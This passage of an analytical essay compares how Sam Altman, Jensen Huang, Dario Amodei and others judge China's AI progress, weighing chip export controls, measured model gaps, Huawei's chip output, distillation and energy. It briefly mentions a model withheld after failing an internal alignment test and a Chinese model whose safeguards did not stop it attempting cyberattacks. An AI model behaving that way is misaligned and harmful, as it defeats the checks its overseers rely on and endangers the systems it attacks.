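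Altman was more specific about how to compete. OpenAI had just released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since 2019. He said that without them, most of the world would have built on Chinese open-weight models, and that this "loomed large" in the decision to release them. NDTV's *OpenAI CEO Sounds Alarm On China's Next-Gen AI Advances* names DeepSeek and Kimi K2, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, as the competition. The release was commercial diplomacy that addressed the spread of AI models, which chip controls affect only indirectly. But some developers found the models underwhelming, and OpenAI later did not sign an industry letter supporting American open models, which The Next Web's *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch* calls awkward.

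In February 2026 Altman told CNBC that Chinese technology companies' progress was "remarkable" and that they were near the frontier in some areas, according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Calls China’s AI Rise ‘Remarkable’* (2026).

OpenAI's official position softened too. The framework it proposed in June 2026 had one line about strengthening export controls and did not mention China. In October, congressional aides and lobbyists told POLITICO that OpenAI had stopped pushing for controls just as supporters of controls in Congress hoped to add new ones to the annual defence bill. One aide said, "Silence is doing Nvidia's work for it." A lobbyist thought the company did not want to challenge the president.

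Stan (2026), in *OpenAI goes quiet on China chip controls, in a win for Nvidia*, points to another possible motive: OpenAI's financial ties to Nvidia. Nvidia put $30 billion into OpenAI in February 2026. In August it agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion for the first phase of an Ohio data centre that OpenAI will lease and that will use only Nvidia's chips. The February investment cannot explain Altman's doubts, because he voiced them six months before it, although OpenAI already relied on Nvidia's chips. The money and the politics better explain why the company went quiet a year after he voiced those doubts.

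### The POLITICO interview

Altman made his boldest claim about the American lead in October 2026, in an interview with Brendan Bordelon for the launch of POLITICO's newsletter and podcast *Decoded*. According to Huxiu's *Sam Altman专访* (2026), a condensed Chinese version of the interview, he said he could not easily express the lead in months, but that OpenAI's best unreleased model was far stronger than any Chinese company's best internal model.

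The claim is plausible, although Altman can only estimate what Chinese laboratories have built but not released. It also points to a weakness in the usual measure of the model gap, which compares public models. When an American company delays a release for safety reasons, the gap between public models shrinks even if the gap between the laboratories does not. OpenAI, for example, had recently held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it failed an internal alignment test.

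He also rejected chip controls more strongly than before. He thought the controls treated chips like the centrifuges that enrich uranium, although a company can train a model in one country and send its parameters to another over the internet. He wanted America to have the strongest models and the most compute, but objected to the idea that only Americans should benefit.

Neither objection weakens Amodei's case much. As with stolen models, whoever receives the parameters still needs chips to run them at scale. The possibility of training abroad is a reason to control foreign data centres too, which the Commerce Department began to do a month later. Amodei also does not want to keep AI's medical and economic benefits from China.

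Altman's worry about concentrated power is a more serious disagreement. In InoSMI's *"Потеря контроля". Глава OpenAI признал* (2026), a Russian translation of the interview, he says that heavy restrictions in the name of safety could leave a few companies, or worse, a single country, with far too much power. He did not name the country, so the warning could apply to the United States, whereas in 2024 he had attributed the danger to authoritarian governments. Yet Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* that Altman had backed Amodei's call for a slower pace on the day it appeared. He accepts some restraint at the frontier but opposes licences for models a generation or two behind it.

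### Huang's statements in 2025

Huang's remarks about China became more alarming through most of 2025. On 30 April, two weeks after the US government halted sales of the H20, he told reporters at the Hill and Valley Forum in Washington that China was "not behind", then that it was very close behind America. He called the contest a long-term, "infinite" race. On 21 May, at the Computex trade fair in Taipei, he called the export controls a failure. He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent in four years, and that the controls had given Chinese chipmakers the determination and government support to speed up.

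In late September, on the BG2 podcast, Huang mocked people who thought China was two or three years behind in making chips. "They're nanoseconds behind us," he said. On 5 November, he told the Financial Times at its AI summit in London that "China is going to win the AI race". Three days earlier, President Trump had said he would keep Nvidia's most advanced chips for the United States.

Within hours, Nvidia published a statement from Huang that China was "nanoseconds behind America in AI" and that it was vital for America to win. He no longer predicted an American defeat, but he did not withdraw his reasons for the prediction. The statement suggests that he had meant the prediction as a warning about American policy.

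### Why Huang thought controls would backfire

Huang thought China had three advantages that export controls could not affect. The first was energy. Chinese chips use more electricity than Nvidia's for the same work, but local governments had begun to subsidise power for data centres that use them, so companies could afford to run more of the chips. The second was talent. He often said that about half the world's AI researchers were Chinese, though that figure seems to count them by origin, and many work in the United States. Finally, he thought American states might produce 50 different sets of AI rules, while China encouraged companies to use the technology.

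He argues that a ban on Nvidia's chips makes this worse, because Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia buy from Huawei, which spends the revenue on better chips and eventually sells them abroad. His argument holds only if Huawei can make enough chips.

The other effect works through software. Most AI developers write programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, which runs only on Nvidia's chips. Each program written for CUDA gives the next customer another reason to buy those chips. If Chinese developers have to switch to Huawei's platform, they will improve its tools and design their models to run best on Huawei's chips. Many of those models are open-weight, so companies in other countries that adopt them will have a reason to buy Huawei's chips too. In Washington in October 2025, Huang said a policy that lost America half the world's AI developers would hurt America more than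 China in the long run.

The software argument is stronger because it explains how a ban in China could lose American companies customers elsewhere. But it holds only if Beijing lets Chinese companies stay dependent on Nvidia. When the H20 returned, the research firm Rhodium Group objected that keeping China dependent on American technology conflicts with China's drive to stop using it. Beijing's reluctance to let in the H200 supports this objection.

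Huang himself had given a reason for this caution in July 2025, when CNN asked whether his chips might help the Chinese military. He said the military would not rely on them because America could cut off the supply at any time. Chinese companies face the same risk, as they learned from the H20. Huang could argue that the controls created this distrust, and he would be partly right, but Nvidia cannot regain these companies' trust simply by getting permission to sell again.

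### "Generations ahead"

Huang gave a more careful assessment at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington on 3 December 2025. He divided AI into five layers: energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. He said China had about twice as much energy as the United States and could build much faster. America's best models were about six months ahead, he said, but China was well ahead in open-weight models. He called America "generations ahead" in chips, but warned against assuming that China could not manufacture.

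As a view of AI overall, this fits his November statement fairly well, since a country can be ahead in chips and behind in energy. It is much harder to reconcile with his remark on the September podcast that China was nanoseconds behind, because he was talking about chips then.

Huang's case for selling to China is strongest if Chinese companies could get by with Chinese chips but Nvidia's are still clearly better. That may well be true, but it isn't what either of his slogans claims. If Nvidia's chips really are generations ahead, selling them gives China something it cannot make for years, which is Amodei's argument for a ban. If Chinese chips are nearly as good, a ban achieves little, but Chinese companies also have little reason to buy from Nvidia and stay on its platform.

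Huang's statements in 2026 were closer to this middle position. In January, at the CES trade show in Las Vegas, he said Chinese customers' demand for the H200 was very high. In April he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that China already had enough compute to train a model like Claude Mythos Preview, because it could make up for weaker chips by using more of them and had the electricity to do so. He thought it would be terrible for America if DeepSeek's models came out first on Huawei's chips. Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026.

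### Nvidia's interest in the argument

Nvidia stood to gain a great deal from the policy Huang recommended. Its revenue from China was about $17 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2025, and he said the market could soon be worth $50 billion a year. Helen Toner, a Georgetown researcher and former OpenAI board member, anticipated his argument. Days after DeepSeek's rise shook Nvidia's share price, she told Fortune (2025) that the company might try to persuade Trump that the controls were only holding back American industry. She thought lifting them would be a "huge victory" for China.

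When the government let H20 sales resume that July, Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said America was "solving China's biggest bottleneck". His group argued that the H20 was still among the best chips for running models, according to Axios (2025).

Huang replied that Nvidia did not need the sales. In October 2025 he said that its forecasts assumed no revenue from China and that any sales there would be a bonus. He also argued that foreign sales pay for American research and jobs. The forecasts show that Nvidia could prosper without China, but a bonus of tens of billions of dollars is still a strong incentive. Nvidia would also benefit from slowing Huawei's growth, even if it never made much money in China, because the platform Huang wanted the world to depend on is Nvidia's own.

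Still, people with no stake in Nvidia have reached a similar conclusion. An article from Brookings argues that looser chip controls may be right if superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, is not imminent. It traces the 2022 controls to a belief that more computing power would keep producing better AI. If the decisive period is only a few years long, as Amodei thinks, a temporary shortage of chips in China could matter enormously, and much more than Huawei's growth, but if the race is "infinite", Huawei's growth would matter more. Huang's case for selling therefore depends less on how far behind China is today than on how soon AI will become decisive.

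### Where Altman and Huang part

Altman and Huang both want more electricity, fewer state laws, and other countries to build on American technology, and both came to doubt that chip controls would stop China. But their commercial interests differ, because Chinese laboratories that buy Nvidia's chips compete with OpenAI. Altman complained to POLITICO that OpenAI faces pressure from cheap open-weight models and from distillation. He said every technical defence against distillation has a drawback, since locking down access would also make the product less useful. More chips would let Chinese companies train cheap open-weight models and serve them to more people.

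They also mean different things by an American platform. OpenAI's 2025 proposals would have had other countries use American models in data centres free of Chinese equipment, with China shut out. Huang would have counted the worldwide spread of DeepSeek's models as an American success, as long as they ran on Nvidia's chips. That would be a defeat for OpenAI, which released its own open-weight models partly to prevent it.

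## Where the leaders disagree, and what the evidence shows

Several groups measure the model gap, mostly in the same way. They give many models the same tests, combine each model's results into one score, and count the time between the first closed model to reach a given score and the first open-weight model to match it. This gap between closed and open-weight models is usually close to the gap between American and Chinese models, because the leading closed models are American and the best open-weight models have mostly been Chinese since early 2025.

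Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) and a personal web page, *How far behind is open-source AI?*, both use an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The research group Epoch AI has its own index. CAISI (2026), the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, estimated how far DeepSeek's V4 Pro lagged overall. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry for Epoch AI, both deal with hacking.

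The table compares these measurements with what the leaders said. One entry is from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who told CNBC in January 2026 that Chinese models might be only months behind. Another is an estimate by Amodei, reported in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), that covers only the most dangerous hacking abilities.

| Date | Leader's estimate of China's lag | Measurement from about the same time |
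|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Schmidt: caught up or very close | 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3, released in December (*How far behind is open-source AI?*) |
| January 2025 | Amodei: 7 to 10 months or slightly more, for V3 | 9.8 months for V3 (same page); about 4 months for R1 (Raschka) |
| December 2025 | Huang: about 6 months | 3 months on average, in October (Epoch AI) |
| January 2026 | Hassabis: perhaps only months | 4 months on average, January to May (Epoch AI) |
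| May 2026 | Amodei: 6 to 12 months, on hacking | 4 to 7 months on hacking (UK AISI); about 8 months overall for DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI) |
| October 2026 | Schmidt: about 6 months | 6 to 7 months on hacking (Barry); about 2 months overall for Kimi K3.1 Pro, in early November (Raschka) |

Only Schmidt's November 2024 estimate looks badly wrong. The other estimates are within a few months of the measured gap between US and Chinese models, so the leaders must disagree about policy mostly for reasons other than the size of that gap.

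### How large is the model gap?

Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337 on the index that Raschka uses, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December no open-weight model had beaten Kimi's score, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag grows by a day every day until a higher-scoring open-weight model is released, so two careful people can get different answers if they measure it a few weeks apart.

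At release, R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95 and K3.1 Pro was 64, so the gap has narrowed on this measure. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December. Huang was therefore right that China leads in open-weight models, and the lead is about three months.

Estimates of the gap depend more on the choice of tests than on the date. DeepSeek V4 Pro was 2.2 months behind according to *How far behind is open-source AI?*, but about eight months behind according to CAISI. One likely reason is that developers can tune their models to public tests, sometimes unintentionally, because the questions end up in the training text. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models trailed by four to six months on nine public benchmarks and by eight to ten months on eight private ones. This comparison suggests that CAISI's figure is reasonable,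 even though CAISI belongs to the department that runs the export controls and might therefore favour a long gap.

Kimi K3 shows that a single ranking can mislead. When Moonshot announced the model in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in a popular chatbot ranking while costing 40 percent less. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* cut its estimate of the gap to perhaps three to five months, from an earlier, debated estimate of six to nine. CAISI and UK AISI then jointly tested the model's hacking skills. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber* reported that it beat the Chinese model GLM-5.2 but could not complete the hardest levels of a test that involved writing working attacks. Amodei's estimate for hacking therefore held up fairly well, although the measurements are near the bottom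 of his range or below it.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares open and closed models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person. Open models were about 4.4 months behind, which means the best closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long. But task length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, though that projection is uncertain because the trends rest on a small number of models.

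All these figures describe released models, so they would not include the private lead that Altman claims for OpenAI. The real gap is longer than the measured one if American companies hold finished models back for longer than Chinese companies do. The outside evaluators that Amodei wants inside AI companies could record when each American internal model reached a given score, but measuring the real gap would also require similar access in China.

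### Do export controls slow China or speed up its chip industry?

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, is much further behind than China's model developers are. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter of Nvidia's output. Its flagship Ascend 950 has about a seventh of the processing power of Nvidia's B300, and half that of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Because its chips are both fewer and weaker, Huawei will produce about 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. David Feith of the Hudson Institute cites an estimate of 1 to 2 percent, but of all American production rather than Nvidia's alone. On either estimate, Huang is wrong that China is "nanoseconds" behind. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay about four years behind Nvidia until 2030.

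As a separate check, Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to study Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, which is probably one of the largest in China. They counted the cooling units on each building to estimate how much power the computers inside could use, then worked out which chips Huawei had probably installed. They estimate the site's computing capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028.

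These figures support Amodei's view in January 2025 that controls could keep China from building clusters as large as America's. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* judged that China could match training runs on about 100,000 chips, then the scale of the leading American cluster. Amodei guessed in January 2025 that the largest American laboratories had two or three times as many chips as DeepSeek. The largest American site now has about 14 times Horinger's capacity. Amodei counted a company's chips, while Cottier and Bye measured one site, but the gap has almost certainly grown.

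Chinese companies have much more compute than Huawei's output suggests, because they also use foreign chips. Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, by the analyst Dan Wang, estimates that the US has about seven times as much total compute as China, and Parrack puts the ratio at nine. Both are far below the 25-fold difference between Nvidia's output and Huawei's. Part of the reason is that Chinese companies rent compute abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), relaying the South China Morning Post, puts the compute China can access in foreign data centres in 2026 at the equivalent of a million H100s. Huawei's entire output for the year is equivalent to about 750,000.

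Smuggling is harder to measure. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a Fortune commentary, says that $10 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips have reached Chinese companies and the Chinese military. If so, the total matches the amount Amodei thought a buyer would struggle to hide, though it may be spread across many buyers. Huang, whom Nvidia's board reinstated 11 days after he resigned, told Congress that the company had broken no trade laws. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) reports that on 23 November the Commerce Department restricted sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers.

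Some evidence also supports Huang. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train new ones. In December 2026, according to TechNode, DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 was handling substantial live traffic for one of its models. Huang had warned about this shift to Huawei. But Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will probably prefer Western chips for training, when they can get them, for at least the next few years, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented.

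More customers also do little for Huawei while it cannot make enough chips. Export controls keep the best chipmaking machines out of China, and Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and get nine times as much compute from each gigabyte. Together, these estimates imply that Huawei's domestic memory supply would support about 1 percent of Nvidia's compute output. If Huawei smuggled in ten times that supply as well, it would still reach only about 11 percent.

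Rhodium Group compares two policies. If Washington lets Chinese companies rent American chips through American cloud providers, the compute gap peaks at seven times in 2027. By 2030 it falls to five times if China's chip industry grows slowly and three times if it grows quickly. If Washington instead enforces strict controls and stops H200 sales, the gap reaches 12 times in 2027. By 2030 it is 17 times if China's chip industry grows slowly and five times if it grows quickly.

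These numbers allow a simple test of Huang's argument. Suppose he is entirely right that China's chip industry grows quickly under strict controls and slowly under loose ones. The gap in 2030 would then be fivefold under either policy, but strict controls would give America a much larger lead until then. The disadvantage of strict controls would come after 2030, when China would have a stronger chip industry and could sell more abroad. Wessner (2026) similarly argues in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that controls can delay China but cannot secure a lasting American lead without steady investment at home. Huawei's actual output in 2027 and 2028 should show which growth path China is on.

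### How much do Chinese laboratories owe to distillation?

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. That month, OpenAI told Congress that DeepSeek was also distilling OpenAI's models.

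How much 16 million exchanges would help a laboratory depends on how it uses the answers. If each contained a few thousand fragments of text, they would total less than 1 percent of the text on which DeepSeek trained V3. But a developer needs much less data to teach a finished base model new skills. In its paper on R1, DeepSeek reported that about 800,000 examples, mostly reasoning generated by R1, were enough to make small models from Alibaba and Meta much better at mathematics. By that standard, the exchanges that Anthropic attributed to MiniMax and Moonshot could have helped them a great deal. The 150,000 attributed to DeepSeek look much less important, unless there were others that Anthropic missed.

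DeepSeek told reviewers of its 2025 Nature paper that its R1 model had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning, but acknowledged that the web pages in its training data could contain text written by OpenAI's models. China's commerce ministry has called the American accusations groundless. Companies on both sides have a stake in the dispute, and only the American companies have the account records.

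Chinese laboratories also do original research. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 about DeepSeek Sparse Attention, a design that reduces the computing and memory a model needs to relate different parts of a text. Z.ai, another Chinese laboratory, has adopted it. Moonshot developed a different design that handles up to a million fragments of text much more efficiently. Distillation cannot explain these advances, because a model's answers do not reveal how its developers built it. The advances let developers train and run models with fewer computing resources, as one would expect from a country short of chips. Hassabis said in January 2026 that Chinese companies could catch up but had not yet shown that they could invent something that moved the frontier forward.

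The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's uneven results. The model came second on one general index and third on another, according to Interconnects, but was much weaker at hacking. Distillation would make sense as the cause if American models refuse to write attacks, because their answers would then contain few examples to copy. But Moonshot may have spent less on training for hacking, and the private benchmarks show a larger gap for open models in general.

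Amodei's account of how China keeps up is now getting a better test. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, writes that Washington and the American laboratories moved in November to block smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation all at once. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the gap could widen to as much as nine months. If it does, Chinese laboratories evidently depended on American technology, but it will be hard to tell whether losing the chips or the model outputs hurt them more. If the gap stays at three months, Amodei's account will look much weaker.

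### Does a lead of months matter?

Amodei and, at times, Schmidt think a short lead could grow because AI helps build better AI. Suppose China follows the same path as America, six months behind, and AI then makes research four times as fast. In the six months before China reaches the same point, America makes as much progress as it used to make in two years. China is still six months behind, but the difference in ability is four times as large. That difference would grow further if having less compute kept China from speeding up as much, which is why Parrack cares more about compute than about how many months behind China is.

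Rhodium Group considers this the central question in the debate over controls. It says AI cannot yet build its successors without human help, but may be getting close. Huang treats AI that can do this as another step in the technology's normal development. So far, the gap between released American and Chinese models has shrunk while American laboratories have used AI for more of their research, which counts against the idea that leads compound. This is weak evidence because laboratories can use their best unreleased models for research, and Chinese companies cannot distil those models without access to them.

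Anthropic's example of Claude Mythos Preview suggested that a short lead matters for hacking even if it never grows. CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting attacks, so a lead of four to seven months gives defenders roughly that long to prepare.

In ordinary business use, price often matters more. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's technology chief, told Axios that using a frontier model for everyday work was like "driving a Ferrari to Whole Foods", and that cheaper models could cost up to 50 times less. An investor expected open models to eventually handle 95 percent of companies' requests. But a good free model is not always widely adopted. CAISI found that a month after its release, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, the best Chinese model of November 2025, had less than 5 percent as many downloads as OpenAI's gpt-oss had a month after its own release. This was probably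 because few people can run a model with a trillion parameters. Still, the figure supports Altman's decision to compete with Chinese open-weight models by releasing American ones.

China's government has also set goals that do not depend on having the best model. A plan from August 2025 calls for adoption of new AI devices and agents to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. But Chinese companies have not necessarily given up on the frontier. Interconnects calls Kimi K3 a true frontier model, and Moonshot probably would not have paid to train it if it wanted only cheap, adequate AI.

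Energy is China's clearest advantage, as Huang has argued. In *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (2026), Yew and Wen think the country's vast programme of new power plants could help narrow the AI gap. Elon Musk went further in January 2026 and predicted that China would far exceed the rest of the world in AI compute. But cheap electricity will help China much more once it has enough chips to use it. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the computers at Horinger draw 170 megawatts. Matching Colossus 2 at the same efficiency would take about 2,400 megawatts, which China could probably supply, and about 1.6 million chips, which is slightly more than Huawei will make in 2026.

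China is already using its advantage in manufacturing. According to the International Federation of Robotics, Chinese factories installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined, while American factories installed about 34,000. Most of those robots do not need a frontier model. If AI's main effect over the next decade is to make factories more productive, an American lead of three or even nine months in models will matter little. But that lead could matter more than all the robots if AI soon takes over AI research.
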